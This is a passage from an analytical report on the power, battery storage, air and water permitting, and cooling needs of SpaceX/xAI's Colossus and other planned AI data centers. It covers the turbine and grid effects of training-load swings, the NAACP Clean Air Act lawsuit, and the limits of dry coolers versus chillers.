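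Answering users' questions causes much less trouble than training. Uptime Institute's *UII UPDATE 515* (2026) finds no similar pattern of power swings, although *AI Training Load Fluctuations at Gigawatt-scale* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Pandey, 2025) expected the load to become somewhat more like training as each answer involved more machines. But even training Grok on only a tenth of a 13 GW fleet would use 1.3 GW, and tenants may also train models on the chips they rent.

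### What the swings do to turbines and grids

According to Jensen and colleagues, a fast gas turbine can change its output by 10 to 20 MW a minute. If all 41 permanent turbines planned at Southaven could do that, they would need one to two minutes to follow an 800 MW drop, and by then the chips would have gone through several more cycles.

Until the turbines catch up, the difference goes into their spinning rotors. If the load drops, the rotors speed up and the frequency of the electricity rises above the American standard of 60 hertz (Hz, cycles per second). If the load jumps, they slow down. The initial rate of change is

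*df/dt* = *f* × Δ*P* ÷ (2 × *H* × *S*)

where *f* is the normal frequency, Δ*P* the sudden change in load, *S* the total rating of the running generators, and *H* the number of seconds for which the energy in the rotors could supply full output. Assume that *H* is 3 seconds. For a 1.2 GW plant with no grid connection, an 800 MW drop gives 60 × 0.8 ÷ (2 × 3 × 1.2), or about 6.7 Hz per second. The frequency would leave the normal range of 59.9 to 60.1 Hz in about 15 milliseconds and be 3 Hz too high in under half a second.

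The same drop would move the frequency by only 0.02 Hz per second on a grid with 400 GW of generators running, roughly the size of the eastern United States grid. The TVA connection should therefore make Colossus II much steadier, but it also exposes TVA and its neighbors to the swings.

Repeated swings can also cause resonance, in which small pushes at the right rhythm build into a large oscillation. Choukse and colleagues found that most of the energy in one job's power swings was between 0.2 and 3 Hz. That range overlaps the frequencies at which long transmission lines resonate (below 1 Hz) and neighboring generators can oscillate against each other (1 to 2.5 Hz). Turbine shafts twist back and forth at about 7 Hz and above, so the strongest swings are mostly too slow to excite them. But abrupt jumps also contain weaker, faster components. An even on-off pattern that repeats once a second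 has a 7 Hz component one-seventh as strong as the main one, which is still considerable when the swing is hundreds of megawatts. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) explains that the rhythm changes from run to run with the model and the hardware, so operators cannot solve the problem by tuning once.

In January 2019, a faulty power plant in Florida caused such an oscillation, with swings of about 200 MW, a quarter of the 800 MW in the example above. The oscillation stopped only when the plant went out of service. Choukse and colleagues report no serious disruption, but Jensen and colleagues, apparently describing the same event, write that it damaged generators hundreds of miles away.

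Some evidence points to damage at data centers themselves. *AI's volatile power demand is damaging its own data centers* (Malik, 2026) draws on interviews with more than three dozen power experts, several of whom said that cranks had broken off small gas engines. One unnamed person said that turbines at Colossus in Memphis had cracked and that batteries were installed to reduce the strain. SpaceX did not respond to a request for comment. A single anonymous account is weak evidence about Colossus, but the chief executive of a British hydrogen company also described cracked turbines at much smaller sites.

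Utilities also worry about data centers disconnecting all at once. Many data centers switch to backup power when the grid's voltage dips several times in a row. In July 2024, a fault on a power line in Virginia caused 1.5 GW of data centers to switch at the same time. The Texas grid operator has calculated that losing 2.6 GW at once could start a chain of blackouts. SpaceX's planned site in Arizona would be more than twice that size, though it would connect to a different, larger grid.

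### The remedies and their costs

Engineers can smooth the load in the chips, in the racks or at the edge of the site.

| Remedy | Swings it can smooth | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software that runs dummy calculations | about a second and longer | wasted electricity and up to 5% of training speed | a software fault exposes the full swing |
| Power floor and ramp limits in the GPU | fractions of a second and longer | about 10% more energy | still allows swings of 20% of the GPU's rated power |
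| Capacitors in the rack | up to about 60 milliseconds | part of the price of a GB300 rack | too little energy for a longer pause |
| Batteries in the rack | milliseconds to about half a minute | extra hardware and space in every rack | too small for the start or end of a large job |
| Battery for the whole site | seconds to hours | roughly $190 to $400 per kilowatt-hour | no protection for equipment inside the building |

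Dummy calculations keep the GPUs busy during pauses. Choukse and colleagues built a version called Firefly, which could hold a GPU at its full rated power and slowed the real work by less than 5 percent. But it tied up CPUs, which had to check the GPUs' power every millisecond, and a failure in the dummy calculations could crash the training job.

Nvidia's newer GPUs can do something similar in hardware. The operator sets a minimum power level and limits how fast power may rise or fall. In a simulation with the minimum at 90 percent of rated power, the job used 10.5 percent more energy. The GPU can still briefly overshoot to 110 percent, so a 100 MW job could swing by 20 MW. If the utility allowed only 10 MW, this method alone would not be enough.

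An operator would rather waste energy than slow the chips, because lost computing costs more. In the earlier example, a gigawatt of chips running on simple-cycle turbines burned about $470 million of gas a year, so burning 10.5 percent more would cost about $50 million. Losing 5 percent of the computing would cost up to $500 million a year, at the earlier figure of $10 million in annual revenue per megawatt.

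Hardware smoothing may not last as long as the chips, however. Choukse and colleagues considered its expected life reasonable compared with a GPU's typical five years, while Oracle's *A Tiny GPU Heartbeat for Smoothing AI Power Spikes* gives one to two years, depending on use. Oracle was describing its own software alternative, but it also operates such racks.

Storage avoids the waste by charging during pauses and discharging when the chips start up again. Jensen and colleagues tested a rack-level design on a 10 kW prototype, less than a tenth of the power a full AI rack draws, and it spread a sudden 80 percent drop in power over at least 30 seconds. They prefer rack storage to a site battery, which leaves the wiring and converters inside the building exposed to every swing. Choukse and colleagues recommend combining GPU controls for when jobs start and stop, rack storage for the repeated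 swings, and perhaps a site battery for very large clusters.

The GB300 racks that SpaceX is installing already include capacitors and GPU controls that smooth swings in power demand. A site battery would mainly have to protect the turbines and the grid from the swings that remain.

### The Megapacks at Colossus II

Public figures for the battery have grown quickly. The earliest is in Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center*, which reports 720 Megapacks in a July satellite image. Novaknown's *AI’s Battery Backup Still Leaves Your Air With 69 Gas Turbines* (2026) puts their capacity at roughly 2.8 gigawatt-hours (GWh). On 20 August Riley Trettel, a developer at SpaceXAI, gave the TVA board a figure of 3.3 GWh and said the battery was not yet connected to TVA's grid. Knuhtsen and colleagues wrote that by 3 November SpaceX was installing 5.9 GWh, with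 more to come.

At the same capacity per container, 5.9 GWh takes about 1,500 Megapacks. If SpaceX finishes installing them, they could run a 1.2 GW load at full power for 4.9 hours. They can probably deliver that much power, since Novaknown gives 720 MW to 1.4 GW for the first 720 units, depending on the model, so 1,500 could supply 1.5 to 3 GW.

Smoothing the load requires high power but almost none of the 5.9 GWh of storage. Absorbing an 800 MW drop for five seconds takes 1.1 MWh. If a computing job ends and the turbines take two minutes to reduce their output evenly by 800 MW, the battery has to absorb about 13 MWh, or 0.2 percent of the total.

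The system's size should also help the batteries last longer. Malik says that the Uptime Institute and others have seen smoothing batteries need replacement within months or even weeks. Each swing uses a very small part of a 5.9 GWh system's capacity, so the cells should wear more slowly, although SpaceX has published no data on this.

Covering for a failed turbine takes more energy than smoothing swings in the load. The battery could replace one 29 MW turbine for about eight days, or the whole 1.2 GW plant for nearly five hours if the gas supply failed. Spare turbines could then stay off until needed. SpaceX would still need most of them, because an overhaul can take weeks and the battery has to recharge.

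The need to cut demand when TVA asks best explains the battery's size. Novaknown, citing Canary Media, reports that Colossus II must be able to disconnect from TVA's system for up to four hours on request. Running a 1.2 GW load for that long takes 4.8 GWh, leaving 1.1 GWh for other uses. The requirement also suggests that the new TVA supply is interruptible, which TVA did not specify in its August announcement. If the turbines keep running during the disconnection, the battery has to replace only the power from TVA, so its charge lasts longer.

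The direct evidence for these jobs is uneven. The evidence for cutting demand is the reported four-hour requirement and a precedent at the first Memphis site, where xAI committed in 2024 to install Megapacks and reduce its load within 30 minutes of a request, according to LPM. The evidence for backup is a March 2026 company statement that the expanded battery could supply the whole city of Memphis, described in Basenor's *xAI Building 1.2GW Power Plant to Run Its AI Supercomputer*. The evidence for smoothing comes from Malik's anonymous source, who did not specify which Colossus site had the batteries. Fortune (2026) adds that SpaceX was placing Megapacks beside the turbines of its 1.2 GW plant and notes that such pairings help with sudden spikes. SpaceX probably uses the battery for smoothing too, because the engineering case for it is strong.

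Energy that a battery uses to cut demand is no longer available for backup, as Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues pointed out in their 2025 article. After a four-hour call to cut demand that used 4.8 GWh, a plant with 200 MW to spare would need at least a day to recharge the battery. In a cold spell lasting several days, a second call or a gas failure could come before the battery was full again.

### The same ratio at 13 gigawatts

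Colossus II will have about 4.9 GWh of batteries for each gigawatt of load. At that ratio, 13 GW of data centers would have 64 GWh, and the 10 GW planned for 2027 alone would have 49 GWh. These figures count only the power used by the chips. Adding 15 percent for cooling and other equipment raises them to 74 and 57 GWh.

Tesla deployed 14.2 GWh of storage in the last quarter of 2025, 8.8 GWh in the first quarter of 2026 and 13.5 GWh in the second, according to ESS News' *Tesla deploys 13.5 GWh of energy storage in Q2* (2026). At that pace, it deploys about 49 GWh a year for all its customers, including households. Its factories could make far more. ESS News' *Tesla Energy up 84%, 43.5 GWh deployed last 12 months* (2025) put their planned capacity at 133 GWh a year once a new Houston plant was running, and *Energy Storage Market Outlook Q3 2026* (2026), from the US solar trade group SEIA,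 reports that Tesla has since brought its Texas factory online.

| Storage at full load | Batteries for 13 GW | Share of Tesla's recent yearly pace | Share of its factory capacity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.9 hours, as at Colossus II | 64 GWh | 131% | 48% |
| 4 hours | 52 GWh | 107% | 39% |
| 2 hours | 26 GWh | 53% | 20% |

The factory figures overstate the supply available to SpaceX, because a new factory takes time to reach full output and Tesla uses its 40 GWh Shanghai plant for customers outside the United States, partly to avoid tariffs. Without Shanghai, 64 GWh would take about 69 percent of the remaining capacity. SpaceX could also buy from other makers, since SEIA counts more than 250 GWh a year of planned battery manufacturing in North America.

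Cost is a smaller obstacle. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues cite 2024 prices from the investment bank Lazard of $76 million to $157 million for a 100 MW, four-hour battery. At those prices, storage at the Colossus II ratio would cost $0.9 billion to $1.9 billion per gigawatt of data center, or 2 to 4 percent of the $50 billion total. Tesla's average selling price has fallen since, so SpaceX may pay less.

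SpaceX probably won't need the full ratio everywhere. A site with a firm grid connection doesn't have to cover four-hour interruptions, and a site that only serves users has less power variation to smooth. Two-hour batteries would still provide plenty of power for smoothing and enough time to start spare turbines. But a smaller battery protects less against gas failures and may rule out interruptible grid supply, which a utility can offer sooner than firm supply.

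Reliability work can also delay a site. Chris James, whose company Joulent is developing a 2.67 GW campus in West Texas with Chevron, told Malik that engineering it to Microsoft's reliability standard had pushed its first power back from 2027 to 2028. SpaceX could start sooner by accepting more outages. Its count of installed GPUs would not reflect them, but they would appear as lower revenue per gigawatt or as turbines out of service for early repairs.

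Equipping 10 GW of new load with batteries during 2027, in the same proportion as at Colossus II, would take about 12 GWh a quarter, nearly as much as Tesla deployed for all its customers in its record quarter. If Tesla's quarterly reports show deployments staying near 14 GWh through the middle of 2027, SpaceX must be using smaller batteries, buying elsewhere or taking deliveries that would have gone to other customers.

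## Permits for gas plants and construction

A gas-powered data center in the United States needs an air permit for its power plant, water permits for its construction site and approval from the local government. The builder must normally have each one before starting the work it covers. At Southaven, SpaceX ran turbines without an air permit, arguing that they were exempt, and Mississippi alleges that the company also began construction without water permits. The fines SpaceX faces for the construction are tiny compared with what the company earns from its chips. A court order to switch off turbines would cost it much more than the fines, and an appeals ruling that applied to other sites could slow the 2027 program.

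### What a builder has to obtain

The federal Clean Air Act requires a permit to build a large new source of air pollution. State agencies issue most of these permits, under state rules that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has approved. The permitting agency starts from the plant's potential to emit, the tons of each pollutant it would release in a year at full power around the clock. A binding limit in the permit can lower this figure. For gas turbines, the main concern is usually nitrogen oxides (NOx), which form in the hot flame and contribute to smog.

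A plant counts as a major source if its potential emissions exceed certain thresholds. The table compares these thresholds with the potential emissions of the first 27 turbines at Southaven, as given in Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn’t Harm Our Communities*. Earthjustice is an environmental law group that represents opponents of the plant.

| Threshold | Tons a year | First 27 turbines at Southaven |
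|---|---|---|
| Major source, simple-cycle turbines | 250 of any one pollutant | over 1,700 of NOx, up to 500 of carbon monoxide |
| Major source, plant with a steam turbine | 100 of any one pollutant | no steam turbine |
| Federal operating permit | 100 of any one pollutant | as above, plus up to 180 of fine particles |
| Major source of hazardous pollutants | 10 of one, or 25 in total | 19 of formaldehyde |

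The owner of a major source of air pollution must install the best available pollution controls and use computer models to show that the surrounding air will stay within federal limits. The public can comment, and the agency may take up to a year to decide after receiving a complete application. A smaller source needs only a simpler state permit, which can take weeks, so many builders accept a binding cap that keeps emissions just under the major-source threshold. Splitting one plant into several doesn't avoid the threshold, because agencies generally add up the emissions of neighboring units with the same owner.

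The EPA said in 2025 that it would let builders start on parts of a site that emit nothing, such as data halls, before they have an air permit. A late permit would then delay the site's electricity more than its data halls.

Construction that disturbs an acre or more usually also needs a stormwater permit, which requires the builder to install barriers and basins that keep rain from washing mud and chemicals into streams. Most states have a standard version that takes a few weeks to get. Filling in a wetland or stream requires a separate permit from the US Army Corps of Engineers, which can take many months to get. The city or county then decides on zoning, the site plan and building permits, and how quickly it acts depends mostly on how much it wants the project.

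### Whether a turbine on a trailer is mobile

Clean Air Act rules treat engines that move, such as those in bulldozers, differently from fixed plants. Manufacturers of these engines must meet emission standards, but a contractor needs no construction permit to use a bulldozer on a site. The rules treat some portable engines the same way if they stay in one place for no more than 12 months.

xAI contended that its trailer-mounted turbines were temporary mobile units of this kind. The Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) accepted that, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *DOJ Motion Raises Questions About Clean Air Act Citizen Suits*. There is a practical case for some such exemption. Utilities rent these machines after storms and breakdowns, and a year-long review would defeat the purpose.

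In Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Asks Judge to Order Elon Musk’s xAI to Shut Down* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that "there is nothing 'mobile' about" the plant. Each turbine weighs more than 200,000 pounds and is about 100 feet long, and together the turbines could power a city. They arrive on trailers but stay in place while they run.

The wording of the Act also favors the opponents. Its definition of a mobile engine excludes engines covered by the federal standards for stationary sources, and the EPA has had such standards for gas turbines for decades. Earthjustice has published thermal drone footage of turbines running at Southaven nearly two weeks after the EPA ruled that such turbines need permits first.

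Even if the exemption applied, it would have expired. xAI began installing turbines at Southaven on 1 August 2025, according to the notice that the plaintiffs' lawyers sent before suing, published by Earthjustice. The first units would have reached 12 months at about the time SpaceXAI agreed with MDEQ to remove all 69. Replacing an old trailer with a new one would not restart the 12-month period, because the federal rule counts replacements that do the same job. By the agreed deadline of July 2027, some turbines could have run at the site for almost two years.

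### The NAACP lawsuit

The NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its affiliate MZX Tech in federal court on 14 April 2026 under a part of the Clean Air Act that lets private citizens sue polluters. Earthjustice and the Southern Environmental Law Center represent it. The NAACP wants the judge to stop the unpermitted turbines, order the best available controls and impose penalties. Bloomberg Government's *NAACP Launches Clean Air Lawsuit Over xAI ‘Colossus’ Data Center* (2026) puts the penalties at up to $124,400 per day of violation.

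The complaint covered 27 turbines, but Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* counted 59 unpermitted units in June, and there were 69 by July. Turbomachinery Magazine (2026) cited 2,508 tons of NOx a year for 33 turbines, while Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* reported that the latest alleged figures were over 5,000 tons of NOx and 47 tons of formaldehyde. NOx emissions per turbine work out to 63 tons for the first 27, 76 for the 33 and, if the last figure covers all 69, about 72. The increase in total emissions therefore comes mostly from added turbines rather than higher estimates for each one.

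To stay under 250 tons, the first 27 turbines would have to emit less than 15 percent of their potential NOx. Turbines emit less than their potential when they are in reserve or running below full power, but a plant that powers AI chips day and night is unlikely to stay under 15 percent without pollution controls. These turbines are half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school. Earthjustice's *NAACP Sues xAI for Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plant* describes the plant as probably the largest industrial source of NOx in greater Memphis, an area that already fails smog standards.

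xAI asked the court to dismiss the case on several grounds, which Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) sets out. It argued that the NAACP could not sue on behalf of its members, and that states have the main responsibility for carrying out federal air standards. It also called citizen suits unconstitutional, on the theory that only the executive branch may enforce federal law. The Supreme Court had declined to hear two cases raising that theory in 2025.

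On 15 June the Justice Department moved to join the case and end it permanently. It told the court that the NAACP was threatening national security by seeking to cut off power for AI that supports military operations, according to the Mississippi Free Press article *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*. The head of the EPA joined the motion in July, Kanu and Wittenberg (2026) reported in *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*. Earthjustice replied that the argument was meant to protect wealthy technology companies from pollution law.

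On 20 October, Judge Debra Brown let the Justice Department take part in the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but rejected its claimed power to end the suit, according to The Dispute Index's *DOJ's xAI dismissal power rejected in NAACP pollution suit* (2026). Ten days later, Brown denied xAI's motion to dismiss. Bot Mutiny's *xAI Loses Bid to Dismiss NAACP Turbine Lawsuit* (2026) quotes the central findings that the NAACP may sue, that the citizen-suit provision is constitutional, and that the turbines are not "mobile sources" under Mississippi's air plan.

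News reports differ on how much the ruling settled. Bot Mutiny notes that the judge did not decide whether xAI had broken the law. The Daily Memphian's *Federal judge disagrees with Mississippi regulator, lets lawsuit against SpaceX proceed* describes a finding that the construction likely violated state air rules. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiffs' facts are true, so the plaintiffs must still prove the emissions. But the meaning of "mobile source" is a question of law, and the judge's interpretation removes xAI's main defense unless the judge or an appeals court changes it.

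The request for an immediate shutdown seems to be undecided. The plaintiffs filed it on 6 May and were still waiting for a hearing in June, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's xAI Gets Trump DOJ Backing*. Earthjustice's list of case updates includes the two October rulings but no decision on an injunction. Before granting one ahead of trial, the judge would have to weigh the plaintiffs' chance of winning, the harm to each side and the public interest. The October ruling improves the NAACP's chance of winning. The national-security argument did not get the case dismissed, but it may still count when the judge weighs the harm. The July agreement also lets SpaceX argue that the problem is already ending.

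### The permanent plant and the water violations

Mississippi issued the air permit for the 41 permanent turbines in March 2026. In *Groups appeal air permit for xAI's personal power plant in North Mississippi* (2026), the Southern Environmental Law Center announced an appeal on behalf of the NAACP and two other groups, who said the permit violated the law and threatened the health of nearby families. Ireland (2026) reported in *Mississippi Permit Board Affirms Past Ruling Allowing SpaceX's Turbines in Southaven* that the state's Permit Board heard the case on 9 and 10 November and upheld the permit.

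The Daily Memphian's *Mississippi regulator affirms SpaceXAI turbine permits* described the result as the regulator ruling in favor of itself. The ruling is therefore weak evidence of how an independent court would decide, especially since Judge Brown had just rejected the same regulator's view of the temporary units. The NAACP suit is a separate dispute, though, because a permanent turbine with a permit does not depend on the mobile exemption. SpaceX could lose that suit and still keep the plant it needs in the long run.

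MZX Tech had applied for water permits to build on its growing Southaven property, which includes the site of a planned $20 billion data center. At a meeting in July, MDEQ officials learned that the company had already started construction, according to Daily Press' *SpaceXAI started Southaven data center construction without water permits, Mississippi alleges* (2026). Inspectors visited the next day and found unprotected storm drains and too little dust control. The work had affected about 30 acres, and one of the properties borders a creek.

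MDEQ sent two notices of violation on 10 August, each carrying the maximum penalty of $25,000 for every day work continued without a permit. In October SpaceX told investors that the penalties might reach $6.1 million in total and that it was negotiating a single settlement. Neither side has explained the figure. It equals 244 daily penalties, which could mean about eight months of work at one property or four months at each of two.

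### The Texas permit and the new governor

In Texas, SpaceX used a faster route by applying for a standard permit, which the state had written in advance. On 8 September its consultants submitted the application to the Texas Commission on Environmental Quality (TCEQ) for a gas plant near the Port of Brownsville, along with a one-page cover letter and a $900 fee. The 956 Report's *35 Gas Turbines, One Data-Processing Code* (2026) examined the filing, which covers 35 temporary turbines totaling about 748 MW and eight permanent ones to replace them. SpaceX did not mention a data center, but it gave data processing as the site's main industry.

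The plant qualifies because SpaceX accepted a NOx cap 1.14 tons below the federal threshold for a major source. The cap averages about 7 tons per turbine, a ninth of the figure for the first Southaven units, although the Texas turbines are slightly larger on average. SpaceX can meet it by cleaning the exhaust, running the turbines for fewer hours or both. Its filing includes exhaust treatment. The usual equipment sprays ammonia into the exhaust ahead of a catalyst and can remove about 90 percent of the NOx. Such controls probably make temporary turbines much easier to permit but add expense and installation time.

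TCEQ issued the permit on 16 November. *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026) links it to the company's $24 billion campus in the Rio Grande Valley. "Early" means before the planned end of a political pause, not faster than a normal review. In September, Governor Greg Abbott had told TCEQ to pause approvals related to data centers until 10 December. SpaceX got its permit 69 days after filing, even though the pause was in effect for most of that time.

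State records support the report. Cleanview checks TCEQ's permit database every day, and *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again* (Thomas, 2026) lists the SpaceX approval among those found there, which totaled 2.9 GW in a few days. Scott counted eight power plant permits in the database on 16 November, three of them for SpaceX, but described only one. The environmental group FracTracker Alliance also obtained the permit through a public records request. TCEQ has confirmed that it resumed approvals, according to *Texas officials resume environmental permits for data centers* (Foxhall, 2026).

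SpaceX again seems to have started installing turbines before it had a permit. Thomas saw temporary turbines being installed in satellite images taken before the approval, and environmental groups complained to TCEQ three days before it issued the permit. SpaceX answered that federal law lets such turbines run for up to a year without a permit. Judge Brown rejected a similar argument, but the judge was interpreting Mississippi's air plan, and the ruling does not bind a court in Texas. An appeal could change that, because the Fifth Circuit hears federal appeals from both states. xAI has already asked that court to pause the NAACP case.

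Opponents have less chance to object in Texas than in Mississippi. The Texas Tribune's *Planned Texas data centers could emit significant pollution* (2026) reports that regulators were letting data centers start hundreds of new pollution sources with no public notice or environmental review. Local approval may also be easy. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer* reports that Starbase, the company town around SpaceX's rocket site, is holding a December hearing on the project.

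However, Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, who takes office on 19 January 2027 and has promised a longer pause until the legislature passes stricter rules. Thomas expects TCEQ to approve another 6 to 10 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers before she takes office. The SpaceX permit covers enough generation for about 0.5 GW of chips with normal reserves, on a site that Tom's Hardware puts at 10 GW. Unless TCEQ approves SpaceX's other applications by January, most of that site may have to wait for the new rules.

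A pause on new approvals would probably not affect existing permits. Developers in Texas already hold permits for 24 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers, and only about 3 GW of this is running or under construction. SpaceX could buy some of these projects or become a customer. It would then avoid the wait for a permit but would still need the equipment the permit specifies.

### What an adverse ruling would cost

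If the judge ordered all the temporary turbines at Southaven to stop in January 2027, six months before the agreed date, and all 69 were still running, SpaceX would lose the power for about 0.8 GW of chips. At Cleanview's $10 million a year per megawatt, it would lose about $4 billion in revenue over the six months. The loss would be smaller if permanent turbines had already taken over, or if the new TVA connection could replace the lost power. The order would hardly affect the total at the end of 2027, because the temporary turbines have to leave by July anyway.

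Losing the permanent permit would be worse. If a state court canceled it and a new review took a year, Southaven could have no turbines after July, and SpaceX would lack power for 0.8 GW of chips into 2028. This seems unlikely, since courts often leave a permit in force while the agency corrects it.

The greatest risk is a precedent that stops SpaceX from using unpermitted turbines to start new sites. Its cost depends on how many of the 10 GW of new chips need such turbines and how long they would have to wait for permits. If SpaceX adds chips at an even rate through 2027, the shortfall at the end of the year is

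shortfall = 10 GW × share of chips affected × months of delay ÷ 12

| Share of new chips affected | 2 months, as with a simple state permit | 6 months | 12 months, as with a slow major-source review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 GW | 0.5 GW | 1.0 GW |
| 25% | 0.4 GW | 1.3 GW | 2.5 GW |
| 50% | 0.8 GW | 2.5 GW | 5.0 GW |

The shortfall would be larger if SpaceX planned to install most of the chips late in the year, and smaller if it applied for permits well ahead, as most builders do. The two-month column applies only if SpaceX gets the quick type of permit, which the biggest plants may not qualify for. At the emission rate in the Brownsville filing, a plant the size of Southaven would release about 400 tons of NOx a year and count as a major source. SpaceX could get the roughly 15 GW it needs from about 20 plants the size of Brownsville, but each would need its own site.

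Fines are unlikely to slow the program. The $25,000 daily penalty for the water violations is less than one megawatt of chips earns in a day, and a gigawatt earns $6.1 million in just over five hours. The air penalties could be larger. At one violation a day since August 2025, the maximum would be about $61 million by early December 2026. If the judge counted each of the first 27 turbines separately, the maximum would be $3.4 million a day, or over a third of the revenue from the chips those turbines can reliably power. Courts seldom impose the maximum, and even if one did, SpaceX would be left with more revenue than if it had waited for permits.

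Outsiders should be able to see a shortage coming in public permit records. A builder would normally have to apply for a permit by about the middle of 2027 to have a large gas plant running by the end of that year. The permits described above cover about 1.9 GW of permanent plant, but the 1.2 GW at Southaven mainly serves chips SpaceX already has. That leaves about 0.7 GW toward the 15 GW needed for new chips. SpaceX may have more permits under other names, as it does with MZX Tech, and it can buy power from plants for which someone else holds the permit. If the filings traceable to its sites still total only a few gigawatts by next summer, SpaceX will need the grid or other companies' plants for most of the rest.

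## Cooling the chips

A gigawatt of chips gives off almost a gigawatt of heat, about as much as 50,000 home furnaces. SpaceX has to move that heat outdoors continuously, because a chip at full load overheats within seconds if cooling stops. Cooling equipment comes from factories in small units and needs no gas pipeline or air permit, so SpaceX can probably get it sooner than it can get power. But some kinds of cooling use a lot of electricity on hot days, which makes the power shortage worse.

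### From the chip to the outdoor air

The heat first passes into a cold plate, a metal block that sits directly on the chip. Liquid flowing through fine channels in the block absorbs the heat. In NVIDIA's newest racks, the liquid is 75 percent water and 25 percent propylene glycol, a common antifreeze, according to the company's *Hotter Than a Hot Tub*.

The rack loop carries the warm liquid to a coolant distribution unit (CDU), a cabinet containing pumps and a heat exchanger. There the heat passes through thin metal plates into a separate circuit of facility water. The two liquids never mix, which keeps dirt from the outdoor pipes out of the cold plates. The facility water then carries the heat outside and returns cooler.

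The GB300 racks that SpaceX is installing in late 2026 need cool air as well as liquid cooling. Nvidia's liquid-cooled servers before Vera Rubin had cold plates only on the main processors and used fans to cool everything else. Vera Rubin racks have no fans, so liquid removes all their heat.

The amount of water needed depends on how much it warms up on each trip:

mass flow = heat ÷ (specific heat × temperature rise)

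Water has a specific heat of about 4,180 joules per kilogram per degree Celsius. If the water warms by 10 degrees, removing a gigawatt of heat takes 1,000,000,000 ÷ (4,180 × 10), or about 24,000 kilograms (24 cubic meters) of water a second. Supermicro's *DCBBS Blueprints for NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72* sizes the cooling for a single rack at 227 kW, which takes about 5.4 liters a second at the same temperature rise. If the water warmed by only 5 degrees, the flow and the size of the pipes would have to double.

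The same water circulates continuously. If each trip takes two minutes, the circuit for a gigawatt holds about 2,900 cubic meters, slightly more than an Olympic swimming pool. The pumps need roughly 10 MW, about 1 percent of the chips' power.

A site consumes large amounts of water only if it cools by evaporation. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.4 million joules, so removing a gigawatt of heat entirely by evaporation uses 417 kilograms a second, or 36,000 cubic meters (9.5 million gallons) a day. NVIDIA estimates that conventional cooling towers use about 2.6 million gallons per megawatt per year, or 7.1 million gallons a day for a gigawatt. Its figure is lower partly because few data centers run at full load all year.

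| Heat | Water circulating, 10-degree rise | Water lost if all heat leaves by evaporation | Water use at NVIDIA's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 GW | 24 cubic meters a second | 9.5 million gallons a day | 7.1 million |
| 10 GW | 240 | 95 million | 71 million |
| 13 GW | 310 | 124 million | 93 million |
| 20 GW | 480 | 190 million | 142 million |

### Dry coolers, chillers and towers

A dry cooler works like a car radiator. Fans blow outdoor air over coils carrying warm water, which cannot get cooler than that air. An air-cooled chiller uses a compressor, as a refrigerator does, and can cool water below the outdoor temperature. An evaporative tower cools water by letting some of it evaporate into moving air.

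The figures below are rough engineering estimates for a gigawatt of heat, except for the upper end of the chiller range, which comes from the technical blog manishklach.

| Equipment | Electricity, as a share of the heat removed | Water | Land | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers | 1 to 3% | none | 15 to 30 acres | many large fans |
| Air-cooled chillers | 20 to 50% | none | about 10 acres | fans and compressors, usually the loudest |
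| Evaporative towers | 1 to 2% | 7 to 10 million gallons a day | 2 to 5 acres | fans and falling water |

Cooling towers are the cheapest to run and take up the least land, but few places have enough water to spare for them. Dry coolers take up the most land because the water in them is often only a little warmer than the air, so they need a lot of coil to transfer the heat.

Noise grows more slowly than the number of machines. Ten times as many identical chillers at the same distance raise the noise level by 10 decibels, which people hear as about twice as loud, but that can still be a serious problem next to houses. Knuhtsen and colleagues report that SpaceX is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its Colossus sites, partly to settle noise complaints, though the gas turbines there are also loud.

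### Warmer water for Vera Rubin

Vera Rubin racks accept coolant at up to 45°C (113°F), and it leaves the chips at about 55°C. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in January that with coolant supplied at 45°C, "no water chillers are necessary for data centers", according to Network World's *Raising the temp on liquid cooling* (2026). However, Nvidia's own article, which contrasts the climates of the Scottish Highlands and Phoenix, says data centers in some climates may need chillers for perhaps 1 percent of the year.

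Summer heat in Memphis and south Texas is closer to that in Phoenix. If the facility water has to be 4 degrees cooler than the coolant in the rack, and the outdoor air 6 degrees cooler than the facility water, dry coolers can provide all the cooling as long as the air is no warmer than 35°C (95°F). Average afternoon highs reach about 33°C in Memphis in July and about 35°C in Brownsville in August. The air around the equipment can also be 2 or 3 degrees warmer than the official temperature, because rows of coolers draw in one another's exhaust.

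When the air at the coolers is 38°C, the coolers can bring the water down from 51°C to 44°C, but the racks need it at 41°C. Chillers have to remove the last 3 of the 10 degrees, or 30 percent of the heat. Operators can also spray water into the incoming air. Even if a site removed all its heat by evaporation for 200 hours a year, it would use only about 2 percent as much water as doing so all year.

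GB300 racks need much cooler water. The manishklach blog gives a limit of 30 to 35°C, so with the same 10-degree allowance, the outdoor air must be below 20 to 25°C to cool them without chillers. The blog's conclusion that chillers run essentially all the time seems too strong for a Memphis winter, and NVIDIA says liquid cooling in its GB200 and GB300 racks already reduces the need for chillers. On a hot afternoon, though, chillers would have to remove all of a GB300 rack's heat.

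The table shows how much this affects the power plant. It uses the earlier formula and its middle assumptions for losses and reserves, but replaces the 15 percent overhead with separate figures for cooling. Pumps, fans and other equipment use 5 percent as much power as the chips, and chillers use 0.3 watts for each watt of heat they remove, the low end of the blog's range.

| Cooling on the hottest afternoon | Overhead | Plant needed for 10 GW of chips |
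|---|---|---|
| Dry coolers alone | 5% | 13.8 GW |
| Dry coolers, with chillers for 30% of the heat | 14% | 15.0 GW |
| Chillers for all the heat | 35% | 17.8 GW |

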